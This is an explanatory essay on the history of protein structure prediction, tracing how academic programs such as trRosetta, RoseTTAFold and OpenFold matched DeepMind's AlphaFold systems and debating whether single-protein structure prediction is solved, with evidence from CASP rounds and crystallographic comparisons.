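On the 31 free-modelling targets of CASP13, trRosetta's models had an average TM-score of 0.625, compared with 0.587 for AlphaFold's. A plainer version of the network, which predicted only distances, reached 0.537. The distances from the full network gave 0.592, partly because the team had trained it on random samples of each alignment and used it to choose among several alignments for each target. Adding the angles raised the score to 0.625. The team therefore needed ideas of its own, beyond AlphaFold's main one, to overtake DeepMind.

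Yang and colleagues were not predicting blind and had access to sequences that nobody had in 2018, so they warned that they might be overestimating their advantage. CASP14, in 2020, was a blind test. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that its automatic servers performed about as well as the best groups of any kind had in 2018, and some of those servers were open to the public. Baker's group, which came second to AlphaFold2, had built its entry on trRosetta. Computing resources were not the obstacle, since Du (2021) notes that trRosetta took fewer of them to train than AlphaFold.

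The trRosetta paper also includes a test close to AlQuraishi's idea of combining Jinbo Xu's distances with a stronger folding program. The team took distance predictions from Xu's public server and built models from them in Rosetta instead of CNS, the simpler program Xu used. Changing the folding program alone raised the average TM-score from 0.36 to 0.45, a large gain but still far below AlphaFold's 0.587. This counts against AlQuraishi's suggestion that the combination would have rivalled AlphaFold, although he had Zhang's I-TASSER in mind, and Rosetta might have made poorer use of the distances.

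By December 2020, academics had a more accurate program than AlphaFold, but they still couldn't run AlphaFold itself on a protein of their choice. DeepMind had released some of the code with its January 2020 paper, but not the part that prepares the network's inputs. A doctoral student who attended CASP14 wrote in *CASP14*, a post that month on the Oxford Protein Informatics Group's blog, that they and several colleagues had tried to write the missing part from DeepMind's description and had never obtained a meaningful result. Others at the conference reported similar failures.

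### The dispute over the CASP14 talk

DeepMind presented AlphaFold2 to the conference on 1 December 2020 in a talk lasting about 30 minutes. AlQuraishi complained in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that the talk "barely resembled a methods talk" and contained ideas but almost no detail. At CASP13, by contrast, DeepMind's researchers had answered questions freely at a poster session. He warned that the company could lose the field's goodwill if it withheld details, and he hoped it would post a preprint.

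CASP expects its speakers to describe their methods as fully as a published paper would, and the organizers agreed in writing that DeepMind's talk had not done so. They could not force any group to release its code.

Many researchers wanted the code most. The Oxford student estimated that just over a third of the questions in the conference's online chat were about it. John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold2 team, replied that DeepMind was discussing how to make its work available and hoped to announce something in early January. *Deep Mind's AI for Protein Structure Is Coming to the Masses*, a July 2021 *Nature* news story reprinted by Portside, quotes Baker recalling "a fair amount of doom and gloom" among academics. He asked how anyone could keep working on a problem that someone else had solved without disclosing how. Minkyung Baek, a researcher in his group, said she had felt as if she had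 lost her job.

The organizers later judged that the delay "may not have been critical". They pointed out that the full details had also taken many months to appear after CASP13, and other groups had overtaken AlphaFold anyway. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because many groups had learned enough from the 2018 talks to reproduce AlphaFold's results at once, and the 2020 talk gave them much less to work with.

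### Expectations in December 2020

The Oxford student thought there was "certainly not enough information" to attempt a similar model, and that the paper might take more than a year to appear. The student estimated that renting enough of Google's chips to train the final network once would cost between $25,000 and $200,000. The total was probably several million dollars, including all the failed designs and test runs that must have come before it.

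Baker's and Zhang's groups had told the conference that they trained their own CASP14 networks on about four graphics processors for a couple of weeks. The student estimated that DeepMind had used roughly 100 times as much computing power. By the figures in the same post, the ratio was only 25 to 50, since DeepMind's chips were equivalent to 100 to 200 graphics processors. The student expected that if DeepMind published the design, academics could pool their computers and train something slightly worse than AlphaFold2 but still useful.

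Soon after the conference, AlQuraishi and a friend discussed how far ahead DeepMind was. He recalls in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* that he thought academic research would have needed about ten years to achieve what DeepMind had, while his friend thought about two. Their estimates were for academics working on their own, not copying a known success.

The clearest dated forecast about copying came from David Friedberg, an investor outside the field and a host of the podcast *All-In*, who said someone else would inevitably replicate the result within 24 months. All-In Predictions (2025), a website that tracks the hosts' forecasts, dates this one to December 2020 and counts it as correct. It cites HelixFold, a version of AlphaFold2 that the Chinese company Baidu released in July 2022.

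### RoseTTAFold

Baek, DiMaio and colleagues worked from the CASP14 talk rather than waiting for the AlphaFold2 paper. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (2021) lists five features of AlphaFold2 that they had learned from the talk: raw alignments as input, attention in place of convolution, parallel processing of the alignment and the residue pairs, a network that handles rotation, and end-to-end training.

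The team tried networks with different combinations of these features. The first had two parallel tracks, one for the alignment and one for the pairs, and was already considerably better than trRosetta. The team then added a third track for the coordinates of the backbone, so that a provisional 3D structure could influence how the network processed the alignment. AlphaFold2 has no such track and builds coordinates only at the end of each pass. With the same training data, the three-track network performed better than the two-track one.

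RoseTTAFold therefore took the five features from DeepMind, but the team developed the third track and all the details itself. For example, RoseTTAFold handles rotation with the elaborate type of network that AlQuraishi had wrongly expected to find in AlphaFold2. The same Oxford student pointed out this difference in the Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *AlphaFold 2 is here* (2021).

From 15 May 2021, RoseTTAFold took part in CAMEO, the weekly blind test for prediction servers. Over the next five weeks it outperformed all the other servers, which did not include AlphaFold2, on 69 targets of medium or high difficulty. The preprint came out on 15 June, six and a half months after DeepMind's talk.

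Baek and colleagues wrote that RoseTTAFold was "still not as good as AlphaFold2" but clearly better than every other CASP14 entry. Others were more generous. UW Medicine announced in *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all* that the university's researchers had "largely recreated" DeepMind's performance, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues called the two programs' accuracy similar.

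In the paper, the CASP14 models that RoseTTAFold itself rated as high-confidence were off by an average of 2.6 Å, or a GDT_TS of about 80 by the organizers' rough conversion. AlphaFold2's first-choice models averaged 88 over all its targets, including the ones that were difficult for it. A few bad models can inflate an average error in ångströms, so the real difference may have been smaller than eight points, but it was large enough to matter for fine detail.

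The team suggested several reasons for the shortfall. Limited computer memory had restricted the size of the networks it could try, and DeepMind had used far more computing time on each prediction. DeepMind might also have chosen a better design or a better measure of error for training. Baek also told *Nature* that the lab had no deep-learning engineers. The version of RoseTTAFold closest to AlphaFold2's design, whose network produced coordinates directly, did worse than one that passed the predicted distances and angles to Rosetta. The researchers attributed this to memory limits and to having left out the side chains.

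RoseTTAFold was still accurate enough for some of the uses that had made AlphaFold2 famous, including molecular replacement, the technique that solved target T1100. Molecular replacement with RoseTTAFold models solved four sets of crystal data on which earlier attempts had failed, while trRosetta models worked for none of them. RoseTTAFold also needed little computing power. After a search for related sequences that took about an hour and a half, one ordinary graphics processor could predict the structure of a protein of up to 400 residues in about ten minutes. Portside reports that by mid-July the group's server had predicted more than 5,000 structures for about 500 people.

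### Running AlphaFold2 and training it again

DeepMind published its paper and released the code on 15 July 2021, the same day that *Science* published the RoseTTAFold paper. Some observers suspected that pressure from the academic rival had forced DeepMind to do this. The Oxford student suggested the same, but withdrew the suggestion after learning that DeepMind had already promised open code in the manuscript it submitted on 11 May. The public first heard of that manuscript on 18 June, three days after the RoseTTAFold preprint appeared, when Demis Hassabis wrote on Twitter that a paper was under review (*Without Code for DeepMind’s Protein AI, One Lab Wrote Its Own* (2021)). The preprint can't have caused the decision to release the code, though it may have affected when DeepMind talked about it.

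By then DeepMind had made AlphaFold2 about 16 times faster, so that it took minutes to hours per protein on hardware many universities already had. The Oxford student ran it without trouble on a single graphics processor with about 20 gigabytes of memory, for proteins of up to 600 residues. But the sequence databases took up 2.5 terabytes, and the student's laptop failed. ColabFold removed most of these difficulties within weeks. According to *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design*, it runs AlphaFold2 with less computation and minimal loss of accuracy, and anyone can use it through Google's online notebooks for proteins of up to 1,000 residues. ColabFold made AlphaFold2 widely available, but that doesn't show whether other researchers could have built such a system.

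DeepMind had released a trained network and the code to run it, but not the training code or the prepared training data, as *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* points out. Researchers who wanted to change the design or find out which proteins the network had learned from had to reconstruct the training first. AlQuraishi's group, by then at Columbia University, led OpenFold, the main effort to do this, and released a trained network in June 2022.

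Much of the work was preparing the alignments, which took millions of hours of processor time according to *Advances in AI for Protein Structure Prediction*. The OpenFold team published them as a database, and the accompanying paper, *OpenProteinSet*, describes a full training run on 44 high-end graphics processors. On 90 protein domains from CASP15, the retrained network, OpenFold, had a mean GDT_TS of 73.8, compared with 74.6 for AlphaFold2. OpenFold did at least as well as AlphaFold2 on exactly half of the domains. Each mean was uncertain by about five points in either direction, so the difference of 0.8 is negligible.

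OpenFold shows that DeepMind's published description was complete enough for others to reproduce the result, though the reproduction was not entirely independent. To avoid training a first network for the self-distillation step, the OpenFold team used DeepMind's finished network to predict about 270,000 structures. The team also trained on experimental structures released up to December 2021, more than three years after DeepMind's cut-off, but this did not produce a more accurate network.

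ESMFold, which Meta's AI laboratory released in July 2022, was a new program that borrowed from AlphaFold2 without trying to copy its method. It replaces the alignment with a language model, a network that has learned the patterns of protein sequences by filling in hidden residues in millions of them. *Exploring the World of Membrane Proteins* reports that it runs at almost 60 times the speed of AlphaFold2 on short sequences, with some loss of accuracy. Meta used it to predict 617 million structures, mostly of proteins from microbes that nobody has grown in a laboratory.

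DeepMind did not enter CASP15 in 2022, and academic groups again took the leading places. Yang's lab says that its trRosetta server ranked at or near the top in that round, and that the lab ranked first for single protein domains in 2024.

### AlphaFold3

AlphaFold3, which predicts how proteins bind to one another and to other molecules, revived the dispute over disclosure. DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published it in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. The paper described the method in detail but did not include the code. Researchers could use only a web server, which limited daily predictions and barred commercial work. Hundreds of scientists signed a letter of protest to the journal. DeepMind promised to release the code for academic use within six months and released it on 11 November, although researchers had to apply for the trained network.

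Others had already begun to build their own versions. Chai Discovery, a start-up, released Chai-1 in September 2024. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 in November, within days of DeepMind releasing its own code, and allowed companies to use it freely. The developers of both reported accuracy about equal to AlphaFold3's. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had published a version called Protenix by January 2025. In June 2025 the Boltz team released Boltz-2, which went beyond AlphaFold3 by also estimating how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein. OpenFold3 was first released in October 2025, as a preview that did not yet match AlphaFold3 on every kind of molecule.

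The table gives the time from DeepMind's first public account of each system to the release of its counterpart.

| Program | DeepMind system | Released | Lag | Accuracy compared with DeepMind's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trRosetta | AlphaFold | August 2019 | 8 months | Higher, but not in a blind test |
| RoseTTAFold | AlphaFold2 | June 2021 | 6.5 months | Somewhat lower |
| OpenFold | AlphaFold2 | June 2022 | 19 months (11 after the code) | Equal |
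| ESMFold | AlphaFold2 | July 2022 | 20 months | Lower, but much faster |
| Chai-1 | AlphaFold3 | September 2024 | 4 months | About equal, according to its developers |
| Boltz-1 | AlphaFold3 | November 2024 | 6 months | About equal, according to its developers |
| OpenFold3 (preview) | AlphaFold3 | October 2025 | 17 months | Not yet equal on all molecules |

The lags behind AlphaFold3 are not directly comparable with RoseTTAFold's lag behind AlphaFold2. The teams behind Chai-1 and Boltz-1 had a detailed paper to work from on the first day, while Baek's team had a short talk. Several of the fastest developers were also companies rather than academic groups. Counting only academic work, the gap for AlphaFold3 was about six months.

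### Was the result near at hand?

These short lags might seem to show that AlphaFold2 was only slightly ahead of its time. A university laboratory nearly matched it in half a year, so perhaps somebody would soon have built it anyway.

For the 2018 AlphaFold, this reasoning holds up fairly well. Xu had independently arrived at distance prediction before DeepMind described its method, and trRosetta outperformed AlphaFold using familiar tools and some original additions.

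It is much less convincing for AlphaFold2. Baker's group had worked on the problem throughout the two years between the rounds, and its best system at CASP14 was far behind. Six and a half months later, the same laboratory had closed much of the gap. It had the same public archive of structures to learn from and reported no comparable increase in computing power. The main change was that the researchers had learned which general ideas DeepMind had used, and that these ideas worked together.

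That knowledge could save a lot of time. Including or leaving out each of the five features on Baek's list gives 32 possible combinations. At two weeks of training each, about what Baker's group needed for its CASP14 network, testing them one after another would take more than a year. No sensible team would test all 32, but designers also face thousands of smaller choices, and a mistake in one of them can make a good combination fail. Without DeepMind's example, a team whose first attempts failed would have had good reason to give up. Baek's team knew the approach could succeed, so a poor result meant only that its own version needed fixing.

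Within days of CASP14, AlQuraishi similarly expected many of the remaining problems to be matters of engineering, now that a solution was known to exist.

Some of AlphaFold2's ideas were nevertheless already in circulation. AlQuraishi noted that simpler methods of reading the alignment directly had appeared before it. In February 2021, Facebook's AI researchers published a network that used attention on alignments much as AlphaFold2 did. The Oxford student found few surprises in DeepMind's paper, because another researcher had worked out the main elements soon after the conference. The student concluded that superb engineering had made the difference. AlQuraishi was more impressed after reading the paper than before, and found many new concepts in it that did not come from computing power or engineering.

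They can both be right, since an outline can be easy to guess after a talk even if the details that make it work are hard to find. RoseTTAFold fits this reading, because a strong academic group that had the outline but not the details got most of the way to AlphaFold2's accuracy. That result also counts against the student's claim that academics with similar ideas would have lacked the means to carry them out.

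How fast other groups copied AlphaFold2 therefore doesn't show whether AlQuraishi's ten years or his friend's two was the better guess. The field's own pace is a better guide. On free-modelling targets, the best models from all the other CASP14 groups trailed AlphaFold2 by 0.15 in average TM-score. At the 2014 to 2018 rate of 0.09 per round, the others would have closed that gap in a little over three years. From 2018 to 2020, the best score without AlphaFold2 rose by only 0.04, and at that rate closing the gap would have taken seven or eight years. The slower rate probably understates how fast the other groups were improving, because the 2018 score includes AlphaFold's own models. But neither estimate allows for the chance that the older methods would have stalled before reaching atomic accuracy, and contact prediction had already stopped improving by 2020.

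## Whether single-protein structure prediction was solved

John Moult closed the CASP14 conference by declaring that the structure prediction problem was solved for single protein chains. Nature's *After AlphaFold* quotes a more cautious version from late 2020: "In some sense, the problem is solved." In 2024 Hassabis and Jumper shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein structure prediction, and Baker received the other half for protein design. Some structural biologists still reject the word "solved". They disagree with Moult partly about what the word means and partly about factual claims, some of which researchers have since tested.

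### Five problems with one name

In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi listed five tasks that people call "protein folding":

1. predicting the structure of a single domain
2. predicting the structure of a whole chain, which may have several domains
3. predicting the structure of a complex of several chains
4. predicting the main alternative shapes of a protein that has more than one
5. predicting the process by which a chain folds

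Each task has easier and harder versions. A program may use only the target's sequence or related sequences as well. It may have to handle bound metals or designed proteins unlike any in nature. The largest acceptable error may be 3 Å or 0.5 Å. Most people who call the problem solved mean predicting the structure of a single domain or chain with the help of related sequences.

CASP's organizers made that claim most formally in their overview of CASP14, where Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote that the problem of computing structures to atomic accuracy "is solved, at least for single, ordered, proteins". "Ordered" excludes proteins, and parts of proteins, that have no fixed shape. The organizers had already called the fold problem essentially solved in 2019, and in 2021 they added the claim about accuracy. Their evidence was strong for most targets but not for all. In the free-modelling class,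 the best models scored 80 or more on 75 percent of the targets and above 90 on about 30 percent. Later in the paper they used the weaker phrase "an almost complete solution".

Lupas and colleagues considered the problem solved "for most proteins", provided that the program has access to the sequence and structure databases and the target protein folds. They dismissed two objections as semantics: that a solution must bring understanding, and that it must work from one sequence. But they pointed out that a protein's sequence also determines how it folds, how it changes shape and which partners it binds, and they considered AlphaFold2 only a first step toward solving that larger problem.

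AlQuraishi thought AlphaFold2, given a list of related sequences, could predict the structure of a single protein chain to within 3 or 4 Å more than 90 percent of the time, if the protein needed no bound metal or partner to hold its shape. He called the problem solved because the scientific question had an answer and nearly everything left was engineering. The main exception was understanding how proteins fold, which he thought might take 5, 10 or 100 years. He wrote that structure prediction itself was "at the 90% of the problem but 10% of the effort stage".

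Individual failures can't refute this definition, because AlQuraishi expected many and doubted that anyone would ever fix them all. Better evidence against it would be a type of error that researchers understood and had plenty of data on, but still could not correct after many years.

Results for single domains have mostly fitted his view. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* reports that predictors got the fold of every target right in 2024, and calls single-domain fold prediction "nearly solved". In their overview of the same round, Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that AlphaFold2 "largely solved" the problem for single proteins, which is more cautious than their wording in 2021. Predictors still had trouble with truncated sequences, bent helices and the effects of a few mutations. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction*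 adds that the success applies mainly to targets with at least distant relatives of known structure. It also reports only subtle improvement in local details, such as side chains and loops, between 2022 and 2024. If improvement remains this slight for several more rounds, that will start to count against the idea that only engineering remains.

AlphaFold2 also gets some single, ordered proteins wrong. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* (Laurents, 2022) shows five AlphaFold2 models of an antifreeze protein from the snow flea, none of which matches its crystal structure. The protein is a bundle of an unusual type of helix, though AlphaFold2 correctly predicted a bacterial protein that contains the same kind of bundle. The paper also reports an estimate that such mistakes make up only 1 or 2 percent of AlphaFold2's low-confidence predictions for human proteins, since nearly all the rest are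 of regions with no fixed shape. The problem is therefore better described as solved for most single, ordered proteins than for all of them.

Many published statements that seem to contradict each other are about different tasks. Agard, Bowman and colleagues (2022) write in *Solution of the protein structure prediction problem at last* that structure prediction "is solved, at last". Folding@home's *Protein folding and related problems remain unsolved despite AlphaFold’s advance* is mainly about how proteins reach their structures. Gregory Bowman, who directs Folding@home, co-wrote the first paper, and the two views are consistent.

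### Predictions compared with X-ray data

In February 2022 four structural biologists, Moore, Hendrickson, Henderson and Brunger, disputed AlphaFold's accuracy in a letter in *Science* titled "The protein-folding problem: Not yet solved". Helliwell's *The protein folding problem is solved. But the debate continues* quotes their estimate that AlphaFold's best predictions were only about as accurate as structures determined at a resolution of 4 Å or worse. Resolution is the size of the finest detail the data can show. At 4 Å, a crystallographer can usually follow the course of the chain but can't place most side chains precisely.

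Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) made a much larger comparison in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*. They began with the 215 recent crystal structures they had used to test molecular replacement. They calculated electron density maps, which show where the atoms in a crystal are, from the original X-ray data and kept the 102 best maps. To calculate the maps, they started from AlphaFold predictions and did not use the experimenters' finished structures, so any remaining bias should have helped AlphaFold.

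On average, the predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the maps, compared with 0.86 for the experimenters' structures. But the experimenters had an advantage because they had adjusted their structures to fit the same X-ray data. A fairer standard is how closely one crystal structure matches another, so the team also compared 926 pairs of high-resolution structures of the same protein in different crystal forms.

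| Difference | AlphaFold prediction and crystal structure | Two crystal forms of one protein |
|---|---|---|
| Median RMSD, alpha carbons | 1.0 Å | 0.6 Å |
| The same, after smooth bending | 0.4 Å | 0.4 Å |
| Alpha carbons more than 2 Å apart | 10 percent, in very-high-confidence regions | 5 percent |
| Side chains at least 1.5 Å apart | 20 percent | 6 percent |
| Side chains that clearly contradict the X-ray data | 7 percent | 2 percent |

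"Smooth bending" means that a program gently deformed one structure to match the other. This removes long-range distortions and shifts between domains but leaves local errors in place. Both medians then fall to 0.4 Å, so most of the extra error in a typical prediction must come from a slight distortion of the whole chain. The prediction's local backbone is about as good as that of a second crystal structure. But a minority of residues are much further out of place, even where AlphaFold's confidence is very high.

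Crystal packing is unlikely to explain the side-chain errors, because the team excluded residues close to a neighbouring molecule. Errors were just as common among the residues biologists care about. The original publications discussed 733 residues by name, and the predicted side chain contradicted the data for 53 of them, again 7 percent.

The comparison is evidence against the organizers' suggestion that some CASP14 models were probably more accurate than experiment. Terwilliger and colleagues conclude that predictions do not describe the contents of a crystal better than the experimenters' structures do. Their conclusion is about crystals, so it does not rule out exceptions such as T1029, whose doubtful experimental structure came from NMR. AlQuraishi argued that a crystal is an unnatural environment, so a prediction might tell biologists as much about a protein in a cell as a crystal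 structure does. But he acknowledged that AlphaFold2 had learned from crystal structures and might best be seen as predicting those.

The proteins in the test were easier than average. AlphaFold assigned very high confidence to 86 percent of their residues, but to only 36 percent of residues across all human proteins. Many of the remaining residues probably have no fixed shape to predict.

People can accept all these measurements and still disagree about whether the problem was solved, because no further experiment can decide which threshold is right. A median error of 1.0 Å is better than the 1.5 Å that corresponds to CASP's informal threshold, but worse than the 0.6 Å difference between two crystal structures.

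Helliwell responded to the 4 Å estimate by refining AlphaFold's prediction for a human enzyme against X-ray data that other researchers had collected from the sheep version at a resolution of 2 Å. In refinement, a program moves the atoms to improve the fit to the data. The final mismatch, which crystallographers call the R factor, was 21 percent, a typical value for a structure at that resolution. He could also see where a sulfate ion and water molecules belonged. He thought such a prediction could have saved him about a year of his doctorate on the same enzyme.

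But refinement corrects errors, so his result shows that the prediction was an excellent starting point, not that its atoms were already in the right places. Moore and his co-authors were writing about the uncorrected prediction, so both sides could be right. Helliwell himself treats predictions as hypotheses that need experimental data.

The remaining errors matter most for drug design. AlQuraishi expected drug discovery to depend on experiments for longer than most other uses would. Terwilliger and colleagues note that a median error of 1.1 Å may make little difference when comparing distantly related proteins, but could spoil an attempt to work out how a drug fits into a protein's binding pocket.

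*Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* describes mixed evidence on how much AlphaFold2's inaccuracies matter in practice. Researchers reconstructed how known molecules bind less accurately with AlphaFold2 models than with experimental structures. But when they used the models to search for new binding molecules, they found about as many, of similar quality, as they did with experimental structures. The paper cites only two studies of such searches. More of them, on a wider range of proteins, would show whether AlphaFold2 is accurate enough for this work, which AlQuraishi points out is an early and relatively cheap stage of drug discovery.

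Moore and his co-authors also object that AlphaFold2 normally returns one static structure, while many proteins move or have several shapes, and Helliwell agrees. *Fold-switching proteins*, a 2025 review, reports an estimate that up to 4 percent of proteins in the Protein Data Bank can switch folds. The organizers' claim does not cover such changes. The organizers noted that AlphaFold2 sometimes produced varied structures for flexible regions, but that there was too little experimental data to judge them.

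### Does a solution have to work from one sequence?

Some critics argue that a program that needs an alignment of related sequences has solved a different problem, because a protein folds without any information about its relatives. Kryshtafovych and colleagues replied that accuracy on the hardest CASP14 targets no longer fell as alignments became shallower. They added that AlphaFold2 was effective even with a single sequence if the aim was only to get the fold right.

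Feldman and Skolnick (2026), in *AlphaInterp*, tested this dependence in AlphaFold3. They predicted the structures of 400 single-chain proteins, all published after the program's training data ended, with and without alignments. Removing the alignments lowered the mean TM-score from 0.94 to 0.54, barely above the threshold for the right fold. The scores varied widely around that mean, so many of the predictions without alignments must have had the wrong fold. These results make the organizers' reply look too optimistic, at least for AlphaFold3. But the organizers were discussing AlphaFold2 and proteins with few known relatives, while Feldman and Skolnick withheld known relatives, often thousands of them.

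AlphaFold3 needs surprisingly few related sequences. On the 200 proteins least similar to its training data, its accuracy stayed largely intact with only 1 percent of the alignment, an average of 47 sequences. Feldman and Skolnick then chose the related sequences more selectively for 61 of these proteins. Ten random relatives brought accuracy close to that of the full alignment. Ten close relatives, each more than 80 percent identical to the target, hardly helped, presumably because they show little about which positions can change. Even 100 sequences from unrelated proteins did not help, so the network evidently uses evolutionary information and does not just need input that looks like an alignment.

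Feldman and Skolnick conclude that AlphaFold3 resembles an advanced fold-recognition program, which matches a sequence to a known fold. They say prediction from sequence alone "is not yet fully solved". Their view is close to Skolnick and Zhang's 2005 claim that the archive was already complete enough.

Designed proteins are a useful check because they have no evolutionary relatives. *AlphaFold two years on* mentions a designed protein whose crystal structure researchers solved using an AlphaFold prediction. But designed proteins can be much more stable than natural ones, which may make them easier to predict. A stricter test would forbid alignments and use natural proteins from families missing from the training data, because programs such as ESMFold learn about relatives during training.

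The results for the 400 proteins already show clearly that AlphaFold3 relies on relatives. That test would show how much a program can do without them. Whether a method that needs ten relatives has "solved" the problem depends on what "solved" means, though most biologists who use the program can find that many.

### Levinthal's argument and the demand for understanding

Chen, Hassan and colleagues (2022), in *Protein folds vs. protein folding*, argue that predicting a structure is not the same as explaining it. They compare AlphaFold to skipping to the last scene of a film: "we know how it ends, but we don't know why". They still praise the achievement and recall that few people had thought it possible.

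Kryshtafovych and colleagues trace part of this objection to a 1968 paper by Levinthal. He concluded that a protein chain must follow a specific folding pathway because the number of possible shapes is so large. If so, the sequence must encode that pathway as well as the final structure, and a program that predicts only the structure leaves the pathway unknown.

The organizers call this argument fallacious. A protein's free energy, which such systems tend to minimize, falls progressively as the protein folds, and this is enough to guide the chain. Restrictions on how neighbouring residues can be arranged also rule out most of the possible shapes.

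If each of 100 residues had three possible positions, the chain would have 3^100 possible shapes, or about 5 × 10^47. But if each residue lowered the energy when it reached its correct position, whatever the others were doing, and then stayed there, each would need about three random tries, and the whole chain about 300. Real residues affect one another, so folding is harder than this, but even partial guidance of this kind greatly shortens the search.

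The organizers' more concrete evidence comes from protein design. Designers look for a sequence that is most stable in the shape they want, without planning how the protein will fold into it, and many of the resulting proteins fold. Laurents also concludes that a protein's fold depends on which structure is most stable rather than on which one it can reach fastest.

This is good evidence that a sequence doesn't need to encode a special pathway, but weaker evidence about natural proteins in general. Chen and colleagues point out that some larger proteins get stuck while folding and need helper proteins called chaperones. Successful design also doesn't reveal the route that any given protein takes. *How Do Proteins Fold?* (2025) still describes two rival accounts. In the funnel account, many routes lead downhill in energy to the same structure. In the foldon account, small units of the protein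 fold in a set order. Experimenters could decide between them by tracking which parts form first in a large and varied set of proteins. Neither result would change the accuracy of AlphaFold's predicted structures.

Chen and colleagues also want a theory that derives structures from physics and chemistry, as Moore and his co-authors did in their letter. They compare AlphaFold to Kepler's laws, which summarized Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets before Newton explained them. Accuracy scores can't settle this disagreement because it is about what science should aim for. A physicist's essay, *Moving boundaries* (2024), says that the folding problem always had two parts and that the first, structure prediction, "feels solved". *Determinants of Protein Folding Pathways*, a review from May 2026, likewise describes the field as turning from the structures of proteins to how they fold.

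### Have the networks learned any physics?

Whether AlphaFold has learned physics matters in practice. A network that had learned how atoms attract and repel each other should predict accurately even for proteins with damaging mutations and sequences unlike any known protein, while one that relies on familiar patterns may fail on both.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubted that AlphaFold2 had learned a force field, but they thought it must do more than recognize patterns, because possible atomic arrangements astronomically outnumber those in the archive. *From Prediction to Simulation* (2025) makes a stronger case for AlphaFold3, arguing that because training penalizes impossible geometry, the network has to put atoms in physically sensible positions and so learns about hydrogen bonds and collisions. The argument is plausible, but a network that had only learned to imitate real structures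 would also put atoms in sensible positions.

Damaging mutations distinguish the two explanations better. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) changed between 5 and 70 percent of the residues in 200 proteins and complexes. They chose the most disruptive substitutions, such as replacing a small oily residue with a large water-loving one, and concentrated them near the middle of the sequence, which is more likely to end up in the protein's core. With 40 percent of the residues changed, AlphaFold3 on average still predicted the original fold for single chains. With 20 percent changed, its average confidence score was 0.62, above the usual threshold of 0.6 for a reliable prediction. ESMFold's predictions changed much more than AlphaFold3's as the share of changed residues rose from 20 to 40 percent.

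In *AlphaInterp*, Feldman and Skolnick found that this stability depends on the alignment. Without an alignment, AlphaFold3's predictions were already very poor when 10 percent of the residues were changed. The related sequences in the alignment apparently keep the prediction on the family's usual fold even when the target has lost the residues that would hold that fold together.

These results are strong evidence that AlphaFold3 does not account for the physical effect of each mutation. They are weaker evidence that it has memorized particular proteins, because it was just as insensitive for proteins with no close relatives in its training set. Predicting the same fold after mutation can be correct, since natural relatives often share a fold while differing at more than 40 percent of their positions. But evolution filters out changes that destroy the fold, and the researchers deliberately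 picked damaging ones, so many of the altered proteins would probably not fold at all. AlphaFold3 learned from an archive of solved structures, which gave it little chance to learn which sequences fail to fold.

There is also some evidence that AlphaFold2 learned something about how proteins fold. *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (Mehta, 2026) describes work by Chang and Perez, who ran AlphaFold2 without alignments or templates. The order in which parts of a protein formed across its intermediate structures agreed with experiments.

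Mehta weakened and slightly blurred the network's learned parameters in more and more of its 48 blocks, and the predicted structures lost contacts between residues. For ubiquitin, a small and very well studied protein, these contacts broke in the same order as in laboratory experiments. Random changes of the same overall size produced broken chains. The method did not recover the second fold of KaiB, a fold-switching protein. For a protein with no fixed shape, the five versions of AlphaFold2 predicted five different structures.

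Success with ubiquitin alone is weak evidence for a general claim. The most tightly packed parts of the final structure may last longest, which would also explain the order in which ubiquitin's contacts break. Mehta used shallow alignments to make the effect visible, and it is unknown whether the effect would appear at normal depth.

Laboratory work could resolve much of this. Experimenters could make a random sample of the mutated proteins and measure which ones still fold. If most don't fold but AlphaFold3 confidently predicts the original structure for them, it has not learned what holds a protein together. Researchers could test Mehta's method by using it to predict the unfolding order of many proteins before anyone measures it. The predictions would have to be more accurate than those of a simple rule based on the final structure alone.

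## Complexes, ligands, RNA and motion: forecasts of 2020 and results since

AlphaFold2 predicted one protein chain at a time, with nothing bound to it and usually in a single shape. In the year after CASP14, specialists also forecast how well programs would predict what this left out. They had better evidence than in 2018, because they knew that a neural network could reach atomic accuracy and how fast DeepMind could make progress.

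Most of the forecasts come from AlQuraishi's December 2020 post, *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*. He expected complexes of several proteins to be easier than single chains had been, and he doubted that DeepMind could solve the binding of small molecules in general. He did not expect DeepMind to make a comparable advance on the process of folding in under five years, that is, before December 2025. In October 2021, the CASP organizers (Kryshtafovych and colleagues) called complexes "the next barrier in computational structural biology likely to be surmounted". They had ten more months of evidence than AlQuraishi, including the use of RoseTTAFold by Baker's group to predict some complexes directly.

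Nobody attached a score or a probability to these forecasts, so later results can confirm only their direction and, for folding, their timing.

### What programs still get wrong in single chains

CASP15, in 2022, was the first round after DeepMind released AlphaFold2. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* covers 112 evaluation units from 77 chains, with models from 132 groups. The assessors no longer judged template-based and free-modelling targets separately, because AlphaFold2 had done almost as well on hard targets as on easy ones. No group stood far above the others, and most of the leaders used AlphaFold2 in some way. The best entry that did not use it, RoseTTAFold2 from Baker's group, came 28th.

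For comparison, the assessors also ranked AlphaFold2 as DeepMind had released it. It produced many high-quality models but fell a little short of the best groups, most of which had improved its inputs. They collected related sequences from more databases, ran the program on several versions of the alignment and chose among the resulting models. This helped most on the hardest targets, which typically had no template and few known relatives. Alignment depth still separated the good groups from the best, although it had seemed to stop mattering at CASP14.

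The assessors saw no benefit on such proteins from programs built on language models, such as ESMFold, although their not needing an alignment might have been expected to help. The best of these entries came 74th among 118 groups. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reports that a newer program, ESMFold2, has generated an open atlas that greatly enlarges the known protein universe, but a larger atlas is not evidence of better accuracy.

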